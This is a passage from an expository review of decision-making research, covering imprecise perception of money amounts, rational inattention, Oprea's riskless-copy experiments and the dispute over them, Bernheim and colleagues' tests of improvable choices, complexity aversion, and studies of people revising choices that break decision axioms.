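A simpler test doesn't require estimating any curve. Some pairs of gambles appeared in both lists, such as a 20% chance of £500 against an 80% chance of £100. In a list with several smaller prizes, £100 ranks fairly high, so under decision by sampling, people who saw that list should have chosen the safer gamble more often. Across 20 such pairs, their odds of choosing it were about 10% lower than the other group's (95% interval: 3% to 17% lower). The difference is small, but it is in the opposite direction to the prediction.

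Alempaki and colleagues used simulations to explore what might produce the two curves. They gave 200 simulated people a fixed, slightly concave utility function, added random errors to their choices, and applied the same estimation method. When the errors were equally large for every pair of gambles, the method recovered roughly the true curve from either list. When the errors were larger for pairs whose prizes were further apart, it produced two different curves, much like those of the real participants. Two curves also appeared when the simulated people made no random errors of this kind but sometimes played safe because both prizes were large. When the method's assumption about errors is wrong, the mistake seems to distort the estimated curve differently for each list.

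The shift in estimated curves is still a reliable result, but the evidence no longer supports reading it as a shift in how people value money. Neither simulation proves that the participants had fixed utility functions. Alempaki and colleagues claim only that people with such functions could have produced the data, and they concede that in practice the correct model "may be an elusive creature". Until someone finds it, a curve estimated from one set of gambles may predict choices from another set badly, whether or not people's tastes change.

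The re-examination also tested only the effect of amounts that people saw during a session. Under decision by sampling, amounts remembered from years of wages and shopping also affect choices, and participants in both groups had such memories.

### Imprecise impressions of amounts

Khaw and colleagues explain risk aversion without a curved utility function. In their model, people want as much money as possible on average but have only an imprecise sense of how large each sum is. It is well established that people are similarly imprecise when they quickly judge how many dots are on a screen. They can tell 10 dots from 20 about as easily as 50 from 100, so the ratio between the numbers matters more than the difference. There is evidence that written figures also evoke a rough sense of size. When people estimate the prices of products, for example, the spread of their guesses grows in proportion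 to the price.

Suppose someone can choose between a sum *C* for certain and a larger sum *X* with probability *p*. The model assumes that each sum leaves a mental impression *m*. The impression of *X* is a random draw from a bell curve centred on log *X*, with a standard deviation of ν, and the impression of *C* is drawn in the same way around log *C*. The model represents the person's sense of what sums are usual as a bell curve for the logarithm of the amount, with a standard deviation of σ.

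Anyone with an imprecise impression does best to correct it towards what is usual. Someone who glimpses what looks like a very tall stranger should guess a somewhat lower height, because very tall people are rare and the glimpse may have been misleading. For amounts of money, the best estimate given an impression *m* works out as

estimate = exp(α + βm), where β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

The constant α is the same for both sums. The fraction β is the weight the impression should be given. It equals one if impressions are perfectly precise and falls towards zero as they get vaguer.

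Someone who wants the most money on average takes the gamble if *p* times the estimate of *X* exceeds the estimate of *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides and cancelling α turns this condition into

m(X) − m(C) > (1/β) × log(1/p)

The difference on the left is random, but on average it equals log(*X*/*C*). The person therefore takes the gamble exactly half the time when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β)

A gamble is fair when *X*/*C* equals 1/*p*. Because β is less than one, the person demands something better than a fair gamble and so looks averse to risk. The chance of accepting any particular gamble is

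P(gamble) = Φ[(log(X/C) − (1/β) × log(1/p)) / (ν√2)]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

A hypothetical person with a σ of 0.4 and a ν of 0.2 has a β of 0.8. To them, a $20 prize typically seems only 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as large as a certain $10. An even chance of the prize therefore seems worth $8.70, and they choose the certain $10 more often than not. The prize would have to be about $23.80 to leave them undecided. If ν fell to 0.1, about $20.90 would be enough, and with perfectly precise impressions, $20 would be.

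Khaw's model avoids a difficulty that the economist Matthew Rabin pointed out in 2000. A smooth utility curve for total wealth is almost straight over a few dollars, so it can hardly explain why people refuse small gambles with good odds. A curve that bends sharply enough to explain these refusals implies that the same people would refuse extremely favourable gambles over larger sums. In Khaw's model, people demand a fixed percentage extra whatever the stakes, so modest caution over $10 implies only modest caution over $1,000.

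It also makes choices depend on context. Someone who has received $200 might choose between a certain $100 more and an even chance of $200 more. Someone who has received $400 might choose between a certain loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200. Both are choosing between a certain total gain of $300 and an even chance of $200 or $400. But with a β of 0.8, the even chance of gaining $200 seems worth less than the certain $100, and the even chance of losing $200 seems less bad than the certain loss of $100. The first person will usually take the certain gain and the second will usually gamble, although both want only to end up with more money.

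### Testing the model with Columbia students

Khaw and colleagues asked each of 20 Columbia University students to choose several hundred times between a certain sum and a 58% chance of a larger one. The certain sum ranged from $5.55 to $31.40, and the prize was between one and four times as large. The experimenters avoided round numbers so that students would rely on their impressions instead of arithmetic. They repeated each choice several times, in random order, to see how often a student's answer changed.

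The model predicts that only the ratio between the two sums matters. At a given ratio, students did gamble nearly equally often whatever the certain sum, except that they were somewhat less responsive to the ratio when the certain sum was $31.40. The model also fitted the choices better than random utility models with a curved utility function, which likewise had two adjustable numbers. When the experimenters estimated these numbers separately for each student, the data favoured the model over its closest rival by a factor of more than 10²⁶. A model they did not try might do better still.

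A more telling result is that students who chose more erratically also tended to be more averse to risk. A random utility model gives no reason to expect this, because the size of the errors and the shape of the utility curve are separate. In Khaw's model, vague impressions cause both the erratic choices and the risk aversion. Garcia and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same link. They also found that people who were worse at comparing numbers of dots gambled more erratically and more cautiously, which a preference for safety would not obviously explain.

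If imprecision causes the caution, distracting people should make them more cautious. Several experimenters have found that people become more averse to risk while keeping a list of letters or numbers in mind. But Olschewski and colleagues found that distraction made choices more random and had little effect on caution. Khaw and colleagues reply that Olschewski's team measured caution with a random utility model, which had fitted Khaw and colleagues' own data poorly.

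Frydman and Jin repeated the experiment with a narrow range of sums in some sessions and a wide range in others. People responded more sharply to differences between the sums when the range was narrow, as if they could make only a limited number of distinctions and used them where they helped most. Khaw and colleagues' model can accommodate this if ν grows in proportion to σ. This keeps β the same, so a wider range makes choices noisier but doesn't change the gamble at which people are undecided.

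The students could see all the figures when they chose, so better recall would not have changed their answers, but effortless calculation would have, because anyone who multiplied the prize by 0.58 exactly would not need a rough impression. If the model is right, the students could have improved on many of their cautious choices. Some caution would probably remain for larger sums. Holt and Laury found that people became more averse to risk as real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars, which the model does not predict for a person who values every dollar equally.

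Difficult comparisons may also explain the preference reversals between choosing and pricing. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, argue that options are hard to compare when each has a large advantage over the other. A bet that is nearly certain to pay is easy to compare with cash, but a long shot is harder because it offers a much bigger prize at much worse odds. When people struggle to price a bet, their answers drift towards the middle of the range of prices they are considering, which is too high for many long shots. A direct choice between two bets involves no price range, so difficulty makes choices noisier but doesn't bias them towards either bet.

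If this is right, people should stop reversing their preferences when they no longer have to compare bets with cash. Shubatt and Yang asked people to value each bet by naming an equally attractive chance of winning a set prize, and the overall pattern of reversals disappeared. People were also 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on a repeated question if it involved the hardest trade-offs rather than the easiest. Shubatt and Yang interpret the reversals as "expressions of the same underlying preferences". The explanation fits experiments in which people pick from a list of prices better than it fits Lichtenstein and Slovic's, where students could name any price, because it would require those students to have had their own range in mind.

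### Choosing how closely to look

In Khaw's model people can't help having vague impressions, but often they could find out more and decide that it isn't worth the trouble. An employer could interview each candidate for another hour, for example. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), work out what someone will choose if they gather information only as long as it is worth its cost. They measure information by how much it reduces the person's uncertainty, and *c* is the cost of each unit. For options A and B, the best policy leads to the rule

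P(A) = h(A) × exp(u(A)/c) / [h(A) × exp(u(A)/c) + h(B) × exp(u(B)/c)]

The numbers h(A) and h(B) are the person's habits, meaning how often they choose each option, averaged over all the occasions they might face. Habits come from what the person believes before looking. If they expect no difference between A and B, the two habits are equal and cancel out, which leaves the ordinary random utility rule with *c* in place of *s*.

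Suppose that an employer hires from two colleges, and that today's candidate from college A is better by one point of utility. The table shows how often the employer hires this candidate, depending on the cost of information and on how often they usually hire from A:

| Cost of information (*c*) | Usually hires from A 20% of the time | Usually hires from A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 83% |
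| 1 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When information is hard to get (*c* is high), the employer mostly follows habit. As *c* falls towards zero, the chance of hiring the better candidate approaches certainty, whatever the habit was. (The table keeps habits constant for simplicity. In the full model, an employer who could learn more easily would also form different habits.) If two candidates are equally good, the employer still chooses between them by habit, whatever the value of *c*, but has no reason to mind.

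An observer who ignores habits can get the employer's preferences backwards. With a cost of 1 and a habit of 20%, the employer hires the better candidate, from A, only 40% of the time. Under the ordinary random utility rule, the observer would infer that the employer prefers the candidate from B by about 0.4 points. If the same employer later hired equally often from both colleges, the chance of hiring the better candidate would rise to 73%, and the observer would infer a preference for A of one point. The inferred difference in utility would have shifted by 1.4 points without any change in the employer's actual utilities.

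Rational inattention shows how people with a fixed utility function can still make choices that depend heavily on context. But the model assumes that function and provides no evidence for it. An economist who could pick any habits that fit the data could explain almost any choices, as could one who let utilities vary by context. To test the model, the economist has to measure habits from how often people choose each option overall, then check whether people with different habits make the same choices once good information is easy to get.

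If h(A) is zero, the employer never hires from college A, however good today's candidate is. The mistake can last, as it can when someone never orders a dish they underrate. An observer would learn nothing about how much the employer would value that candidate.

### Rents in a new city

People who move to a new city bring expectations about rent with them. Simonsohn and Loewenstein (2006) studied households that moved between American cities, and *Memory and Reference Prices* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2019) summarises their findings. Households that moved from an expensive city to a cheaper one, such as from San Francisco to Pittsburgh, tended to rent more expensive flats than comparable locals, while those that moved from a cheap city to an expensive one, such as from Atlanta to New York, tended to rent cheaper flats. These differences remain after allowing for income and many other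 characteristics, but they fade with time.

If a household has a fixed utility function over housing and money, what it used to pay for housing should not affect its choice, given the same income and the same flats on offer. A lasting difference in how much people from San Francisco care about housing would not explain why those who move to Pittsburgh later choose like everyone else there.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of memory that they published in full in 2020. Seeing a rent reminds people of rents they have paid before, and these memories combine into a norm, a sense of what rent usually is. A rent well below the norm is a pleasant surprise and draws attention to how good the deal is. The household from San Francisco therefore sees an expensive Pittsburgh flat as a bargain, while the household from Atlanta is shocked by every price in New York and settles for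 a cheaper flat. As each household pays rent in its new city, its norm adjusts.

Rational inattention is another possible explanation. Finding out what a given rent will get them in Pittsburgh takes time, so newcomers may rely on what it got them in San Francisco. Their choices would then change as they learned about the local market, even if they never felt pleased or shocked by a price. On this account, a newcomer who received complete information about local flats on the first day would immediately choose like a local. If remembered norms are responsible, a newcomer with the same information would still have the old rent in mind, and the expensive flat could still look like a bargain.

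Better recall could slow the adjustment. Suppose someone paid $3,000 a month in San Francisco for three years and has now paid $1,200 in Pittsburgh for one. If the norm is the average of all 48 payments, it is $2,550, and Pittsburgh still seems very cheap. But if being in Pittsburgh makes each local payment count four times as much as a San Francisco payment, the norm falls to about $1,970. A person who recalled every payment equally well would therefore take longer to adjust than one whose memory favoured rents similar to the current one. Such selective memory also lets travellers get used to the price of bottled water at airports without coming to see it as normal in a supermarket.

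## Gambles and their riskless copies

Khaw and colleagues believe that people are cautious about gambles because they have only a rough sense of the size of sums of money. If so, anyone who could calculate exactly would gamble differently. An experimenter can test how much depends on the calculation by removing the risk from a gamble while keeping the calculation the same. If people still misjudge its value, they can't be expressing a taste for risk, because there is no risk left.

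### Overvaluing small chances

People tend to give small chances too much weight and large chances too little. Whether they seem to like or dislike risk then depends on the size of the chance and on whether they stand to win or lose:

| | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Winning $25 | People value it at more than its average of $2.50, so they seem to like risk | People value it at less than its average of $22.50, so they seem to dislike risk |
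| Losing $25 | People would pay more than $2.50 to escape it, so they seem to dislike risk | People would pay less than $22.50 to escape it, so they seem to like risk |

Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. A concave utility curve can't produce it, because someone with such a curve values every chance of a prize at less than its average payout. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) accounts for the pattern by replacing probabilities with decision weights, which are higher than the true probability when it is small and lower when it is large. For example, someone who values a 10% chance of $25 at $5.50 acts as if the chance were 22%. The theory also includes loss aversion, the usual explanation for the high prices owners ask for their mugs.

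The weights could reflect a taste. A person might enjoy hoping for a long shot, and would still pay $5.50 for this one after working out that it pays $2.50 on average. Or the person may never have worked out what the gamble is worth to them, in which case effortless calculation would change how much they would pay.

### A hundred boxes with no risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate these explanations by having people value the same set of boxes under two payment rules. In one task, 10 boxes out of 100 held $25 and the other 90 were empty. Under the gamble rule, a computer opened one box at random and paid out what was in it. Under the other rule, it opened all the boxes, added up the money and divided by 100. The total was 10 × $25 = $250, so this rule always paid $2.50. Oprea calls this riskless copy a "deterministic mirror" of the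 gamble. It is described in the same way and pays the gamble's average for certain.

To value the boxes, participants went down a list and chose in each row between the boxes and a sure sum, which rose by $1 a row. If someone chose the boxes over $5 but chose $6 over the boxes, Oprea would record a value of $5.50. For the gamble, that value could reflect a taste for long shots. For the riskless copy, it has to be a mistake, because the copy pays $2.50 and the person has turned down $3, $4 and $5 to get it.

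The main experiment had 184 participants, who each valued 12 gambles and their 12 riskless copies. Some valued the gambles first and others the copies. The fourfold pattern appeared in both the gambles and the copies, and Oprea estimates that it was 97% as strong in the copies. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's two answers was zero. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the copies. To measure it, Oprea asked how large a prize people needed before they would accept an even chance of losing $10. Someone who needs at least $16 would refuse a prize of $14. In the riskless copy, where half the boxes hold $14 and half hold −$10, that means refusing a certain gain of $2.

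People who strayed further from the average in the copies also strayed further in the gambles (correlation 0.62). If the pattern came purely from feelings about risk, it would be absent from the copies, but only 14% of participants showed it in the gambles alone. Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from the shortcuts people use to value complicated things and is weak evidence of their taste for risk.

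When Oprea used four boxes instead of 100, which made the sums easy, the results hardly changed, so the difficulty does not seem to be arithmetic. He suggests that people decide early whether to work out a careful answer or settle for a rough one, and that even thinking through what the boxes mean for them takes effort. Their valuations also depended on how he asked for them. Having people name a price under the random-offer rule from the mug experiments, instead of choosing from a list, changed the valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did.

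Oprea also notes that telling people a gamble's average payment seems to have little effect on how they value it. The average is all they need to value a riskless copy, but to value a gamble they must also decide how much the risk bothers them. Someone with effortless calculation would therefore need to know their own attitude to risk as readily as they knew that ten times 25 is 250.

### How careless answers imitate the pattern

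In February 2025, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu circulated a working paper arguing that Oprea's experiment had confused people. Simonsohn summarises it on the blog Data Colada. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a simple gamble and four about its riskless copy. For instance, if half the boxes hold $16 and half are empty, the gamble offers a 50% chance of $16, while the copy always pays $8. Three-quarters of the participants made at least one error. Among those who made none, the median valuation of the riskless copies was their true value, while the median valuations of the gambles followed prospect theory.

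Some confused participants probably took the copies for gambles. Others may simply have answered at random, which can imitate the fourfold pattern. On a scale from $0 to $25, random answers average $12.50. That is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance. Suppose that 80% of people value the riskless copies perfectly and the other 20% answer at random:

| Boxes holding $25 | True value | Mean answer | Median answer |
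|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90 in 100 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

On average, this group seems to overvalue small amounts and undervalue large ones, although nobody in it is biased in either direction. The same people would probably answer carelessly about the gambles too, which would produce a correlation between the two tasks.

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) objects that the critics changed the result by switching from means to medians. Even among people who made no errors, the mean valuations of the riskless copies differed from the true values in the direction that prospect theory predicts, as did about 75% of the individual deviations. This is weaker support than it seems, because random answers on a scale from $0 to $25 would overvalue the 10% copy about 90% of the time and a 25% copy about 75% of the time.

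Oprea also argues that the questions were meant to train people, not to test them. Participants could guess again after a mistake and had to find the right answer before moving on. By the last question about the copies, the error rate had fallen by more than half. People who made many errors strayed further from the average in both gambles and copies, by about the same amount. If they had been mistaking copies for gambles, they should have done so only in the copies, so the pattern suggests carelessness more than a mix-up.

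The two sides nearly agree about careless answers. Simonsohn calls random and half-hearted answers measurement error. Oprea replies that they are among the shortcuts he built the riskless copies to detect. Neither side thinks these answers reveal what participants want, and a participant who calculated without effort would have no reason to give them.

The remaining dispute is about how far the result applies to earlier experiments. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave at least one answer that made no sense, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. Data Colada puts the figure at about 3% in earlier studies, so carelessness probably explains less of the pattern there. Oprea replies that Vieider found similar results with few such answers.

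Simple choices offer a better test, because random answers push the results towards an even split and can't produce the pattern. When Wu gave people such choices, they took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones, but showed no such difference with the riskless copies. Only half of them took the 10% gamble, though, so no majority chose it.

### Can a mistake still be a preference?

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that the pattern can appear without risk but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the pattern as rational, and wrote that it must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also did not confine it to gambles. They based the theory on general features of perception, such as the way people judge brightness or temperature by comparison with what they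 are used to, so they should have expected the same pattern in riskless payments.

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "preference". Oprea uses it for the ranking that reflects a person's real interests, while many economists use it for whatever ranking a person's choices reveal. So a habit of overvaluing long shots can be a preference in the economists' sense even if Oprea would call it a mistake. In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea says he is not rejecting prospect theory, and that his results support one long-standing interpretation of it as a description of shortcuts.

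Someone who wants to predict what people will pay for a lottery ticket can use the decision weights, provided the buyers choose in much the same way as the people in the experiment. The weights are a poor guide to what the buyers would pay if they could calculate without effort. Wakker points out that economists can still use the theory to predict this by estimating the distortions and removing them from people's answers. But that assumes the distortions are mistakes, which Oprea's experiment can show only for the riskless copies.

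### Misunderstanding a problem or failing to optimise

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, looked for reliable ways to identify improvable choices, meaning those that faultless calculation would change. They avoid calling these choices mistakes, because someone who guesses to save ten minutes may be acting sensibly, even though they would have chosen better if calculating took no effort.

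Bernheim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. A person can misunderstand the problem, by overlooking an option or being wrong about what it leads to, or can understand everything and still fail to optimise, meaning that they don't find the option that best serves their aims. Their example of the second kind is someone who dislikes risk but finds it tiring to work out how much a particular risk bothers them, and so picks the gamble with the higher average payoff. No test of understanding would reveal this mistake, because the person could describe both options perfectly.

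A person could also conceivably have the wrong aims, but Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever show this. A critic who thinks people consume too many sugary drinks can show that they don't know the health risks or forget about them, and both are misunderstandings. If someone knows all the consequences and still wants the drink, the critic has no further facts to point to.

Across several experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions, Bernheim's team examined two habits, one of which is caution over small stakes. People chose between two bags of coloured tickets. One bag paid a certain sum, and the other gave a chance of $30. For example, an 80% chance of $30 is worth $24 on average, and the sure alternative was either $23 or $25. The sure sum was above the gamble's average in half of the choices and below it in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages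 would take the sure sum 50% of the time. In the main experiment, with 999 people, those who described each option before choosing took the sure sum 74% of the time.

The other habit is the common ratio effect, which appears when both chances of winning are divided by five. The choice between $23 for certain and an 80% chance of $30 becomes a choice between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this multiplies the expected utility of both options by 0.2, so it can't reverse anyone's ranking. Yet people chose the $23 option 15 percentage points less often in the second choice.

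Chance error may explain some of that drop. Cutting both chances also cuts the gap in expected utility to a fifth, and in the random utility model a smaller gap makes choices more random. If the size of the error stays the same, a person who picks the safe option 74% of the time in the original choice would pick it only about 55% of the time in the reduced one. Bernheim and colleagues set this question aside because they only wanted to know whether the habit comes from improvable choices.

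### Three tests with three verdicts

They used three tests to identify improvable choices. In the first, people filled in a table for each option, giving the chance of drawing each colour and what it paid. A choice counted as improvable if the table contained an error. In the second, people rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100, and a choice rated below 50 counted as improvable. The third test used riskless copies of the gambles. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, written as a formula such as 0.8 × $30, so each choice had a right answer. If people's mistakes with the copies resembled their choices between gambles, those patterns of choice between gambles counted as improvable too.

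| Test | How often people took the safe option | Verdict on the two habits |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% with a correct table, 67% with an error | Not due to improvable choices |
| Confidence | 78% when more confident, 43% when less | People without the habits are the ones choosing badly |
| Riskless copies | 76% in gambles, 64% in the copies | Due to improvable choices |

The confidence test and the riskless copies lead to opposite conclusions, so Bernheim and colleagues examined both tests. The confidence test is reliable but misses many mistakes. In the riskless tasks, people who filled in the table correctly chose the larger sum 97% of the time, compared with 65% of those who made an error. But people with a perfect table still made about a quarter of the wrong choices. The test probably misses more in gambles, where a person has to do more than see which of two sums is larger.

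To find out what low confidence means, Bernheim's team asked 600 new participants why they had been less than certain. For gambles, the most common main reason, given in half the cases, was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Someone who gives that reason may still be quite sure they chose well. The main reason implied a possible mistake, such as misreading the options or relying on a shortcut, in only 22% of cases. (Some people rated several reasons equally highly.) Uncertainty about the payout would explain why confident people looked so cautious, since people who take the sure sum know what they will get.

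Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, disagree with this interpretation. They repeated the survey with 206 people and added a follow-up question for those who said they couldn't know what they would get. In 74% of the cases where this was the main reason, people answered that the unpredictable payment had made it hard to tell which option was best. Enke and Graeber also looked at 948 choices from an earlier study between a gamble and a sure sum. People contradicted themselves more often on repeated questions when the gamble's possible payments were further apart.

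The follow-up makes it unlikely that most people had misread the confidence question. But people can find a choice hard without getting it wrong. A person torn between $23 and an 80% chance of $30 may have worked everything out and be almost indifferent. Enke and Graeber say they never meant confidence to be a general test for mistakes and rely on it only where other evidence agrees.

### What remains when people see that there is no risk

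The third test matters most for Oprea's argument, because it relies on the same reasoning. Bernheim and colleagues suspected that people were cautious in the riskless tasks because they thought the tasks were risky. They tried several ways to make it obvious that there was no risk. In one experiment with 1,200 people, they copied Oprea's method more closely, using the same pictures for gambles and riskless copies, and gave half the participants a prominent reminder that the copies involved no risk.

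Someone who chose only by the average payment would score 50% in the first two columns of the table below and zero in the next two.

| Group | Safe option, gambles | Safe option, riskless | Common ratio effect, gambles (points) | Common ratio effect, riskless (points) | Wrong riskless choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no help | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 | 24% |
| Main experiment, filled in tables first | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 | 11% |
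| Same, riskless tasks described as risky | – | 71% | – | 23 | 35% |
| Same, riskless tasks described as riskless | – | 53% | – | 4 | 7% |
| Oprea-style boxes, with reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 | 27% |
| Oprea-style boxes, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% | 16 | 0 | 8% |

Once people understand the riskless tasks, they show almost no caution in them, but they remain just as cautious in the gambles. With the reminder, people still made many mistakes in the riskless tasks, but no longer clearly favoured the safe option.

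People who made no comprehension errors were, if anything, slightly more cautious in the gambles than people who made some. This conflicts with Oprea's finding that careless people showed prospect theory's pattern more strongly in gambles too. The methods may explain the difference. Oprea mostly asked people to value boxes on a scale, where random answers resemble the pattern, while Bernheim's team asked them to choose between two options, where random answers obscure it.

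A little of the caution survived in the riskless tasks, and doubt about one's own arithmetic seems to be part of the reason. In another experiment, 375 people first worked out the payments and then chose. When option B was worth more, they chose it 93% of the time if only option A had required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only B had required one. Some people seem to avoid an option whose value they had to calculate, in case they got it wrong. Effortless calculation would remove that worry and the part of the caution it causes.

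The results make it likely that many people would still take $23 over an 80% chance of $30 if they could calculate perfectly. In one of the experiments, people who said they had done the sums in the riskless tasks took the safe option 55% of the time in those tasks and 78% of the time in gambles, even though they were capable of the arithmetic. But only about half of all participants reported doing any arithmetic for the gambles, so some may have relied on a rough impression of the amounts, as Khaw's model assumes, without thinking that a calculation would help.

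Bernheim and colleagues are careful not to claim that the cautious choices are beyond improvement. A choice that passes all their tests may still have a fault that none of them detects. They also didn't test the fourfold pattern, so their experiments don't show whether people who understood everything would still overvalue small chances of winning.

### Disliking complexity for its own sake

Oprea treats complexity as an obstacle between people and their preferences. Some economists instead make it part of the preference. Principi (2026), in *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity*, proposes that people value a gamble at its expected utility minus a penalty for how complex it is:

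V = expected utility − λ × C

Here C is the complexity of the gamble and λ is how much the person minds it. A negative λ would describe someone who likes complexity. Principi measures C by how badly a single outcome represents the gamble. For sums of money, that outcome can be the median, which is closest to the others on average, and C is then the average distance from it.

Earlier theories measure complexity differently. Puri's penalty grows with the number of possible outcomes, and Mononen's grows with how evenly the probability is spread among them. Principi compares three gambles to show why the difference matters. The first is an even chance of winning or losing $100. The second has a hundred equally likely outcomes between a loss of 50 cents and a gain of 50 cents. The third is an even chance of winning or losing one cent. Under the earlier measures, the second gamble is the most complex,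 and the other two are equally simple. Under Principi's, C is 100 for the first gamble, about 0.25 for the second and 0.01 for the third. The second gamble's value is low because a person who thinks of its outcome as "about nothing" is never wrong by more than 50 cents.

If a person's utility is simply the amount of money, the earlier 10% chance of $25 has a median outcome of nothing, so C is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5. With a λ of 0.2, the gamble is worth 2.5 − 0.2 × 2.5, or $2.00. A 90% chance of $25 has a median of $25 and the same C, so it is worth $22.00 instead of $22.50. This complexity aversion lowers the value of both gambles by 50 cents, so it can explain caution but not why a person would overvalue the small chance.

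λ also can't sensibly be too large. With a λ of 1.2, the 10% chance of $25 would be worth −$0.50, and the person would turn it down even as a gift. Principi works out the conditions under which the formula avoids such results. In general, the more someone minds complexity, the faster their utility has to rise with the size of the prize.

This formula gives every gamble one number that does not depend on the wording or the other options, so a person who follows it has a fixed utility function. If avoiding complexity is one of their aims, their choices also could not be improved in Bernheim's sense, because his definition lets people care about any feature of the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and C depends only on these. An adviser who ignored the penalty and steered this person towards the highest expected utility would be overriding a preference.

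Oprea's boxes are complex in a different way, because people have to add them up. Once someone understands that the riskless copy pays $2.50 for certain, its C is zero, however many boxes there are. The penalty therefore can't explain why people misprice the copies, and effortless addition would not remove the penalty.

How effortless calculation would affect the penalty depends on why the person minds complexity. Principi describes complexity aversion as a "cognitive component of risk aversion" and mentions the effort of processing information as a reason people avoid complicated insurance and pension plans. If the penalty stands for that effort, λ would fall to zero for someone who could think without effort, and the 10% chance of $25 would be worth its full $2.50. If the person instead dislikes prospects that can't be summed up by a single outcome, λ would stay at 0.2 and the gamble would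 still be worth $2.00. The formula is the same in both cases, so the person's choices between gambles would not show which explanation is right.

An insurance broker might be able to tell why a customer prefers a simple policy to a complicated one that would leave them better off on average. Suppose the customer trusts the broker, who has read both policies and explained what each would pay in every case. If the customer then switches, they were avoiding the work of comparing the policies. If they still want the simple one, the broker has some reason to think they value simplicity itself, although they may just dislike the complicated policy's risk.

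## Letting people reconsider inconsistent choices

People notice some mistakes only when they see two of their own choices side by side. At a 1952 conference on risk in Paris, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to choose between some imaginary gambles, and Savage's answers broke a rule of his own theory. After thinking it over, Savage changed one of them, and later wrote that in doing so "I have corrected an error". He granted that preferences are subjective and in one sense can't be wrong, but thought that in a subtler sense they can be.

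Allais's gambles, which Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, gives in millions of French francs, are easier to compare as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: safe option | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: gamble | 100 | 0 | 500 |
| Second choice: safer option | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Second choice: gamble | 0 | 0 | 500 |

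Within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 1 to 89, so only the last 11 tickets can matter. The payoffs on those 11 tickets are the same in the second choice as in the first, so someone who takes the safe option the first time should take the safer option the second time. Savage, like many people since, took the safe 100 million in the first choice and the gamble in the second. No utility function *u* makes both answers maximize expected utility, because the first requires 0.11*u*(100) to be greater than 0.10*u*(500) + 0.01*u*(0), and the second requires it to be smaller.

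Decision theorists call rules of this kind axioms, and the one Savage broke here is branch independence. Under this axiom, if two options share a payment with the same probability, replacing it in both with another payment should not change the choice. Allais thought that a very prudent person could reasonably break it, since only the first choice offers a fortune for certain. Mongin stresses that Allais presented the gambles as an argument about the "rational man", not as evidence of ordinary people's mistakes.

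People who could calculate without effort would notice the conflict. If Savage was right, they would then avoid it, but if Allais was right, at least some of them wouldn't mind it. An experimenter can test this by pointing out the conflict and letting people choose again, though this doesn't make calculation effortless for them.

### Six rules and the people who broke them

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, reconsider inconsistent choices. They asked participants which rules they wanted to follow before showing them any gambles. Each rule appeared as a pattern of coloured circles with a written explanation. Under the transitivity rule, anyone who chose blue over orange and orange over green would automatically get blue instead of green. Participants could accept the rule or choose between blue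 and green themselves. They knew only that the gambles could pay anything from $0 to $30. Any of their decisions might determine their pay, so they had a reason to accept only the rules they trusted.

About 85% wanted each rule. To find out whether students would accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as a rule that gives green to someone who prefers blue to orange and orange to green. Only about 10% wanted the opposites.

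The students then made 33 choices between gambles, most of which came from earlier experiments where people had often broken the rules. Students who had accepted a rule followed it no more often than those who had declined it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had declined it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, each student saw every case where their choices conflicted with a rule they had wanted. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

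| Rule | What it requires | Changed choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Answer the same question the same way | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same choice when a rejected option disappears | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Make no circular choices | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Ignore a payment that both options share | 55% | 0% | 41% |
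| Independence | Keep the same choice when both options are mixed equally with a third gamble | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | Take the gamble with the better chance of reaching every amount | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All 468 conflicts | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices and still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices. When students resolved a conflict by changing only their choices or only their acceptance of the rule, they kept the rule 79% of the time. The few who had accepted an opposite rule kept it only 36% of the time, which is clearly lower but still a lot of deference to rules that make no sense.

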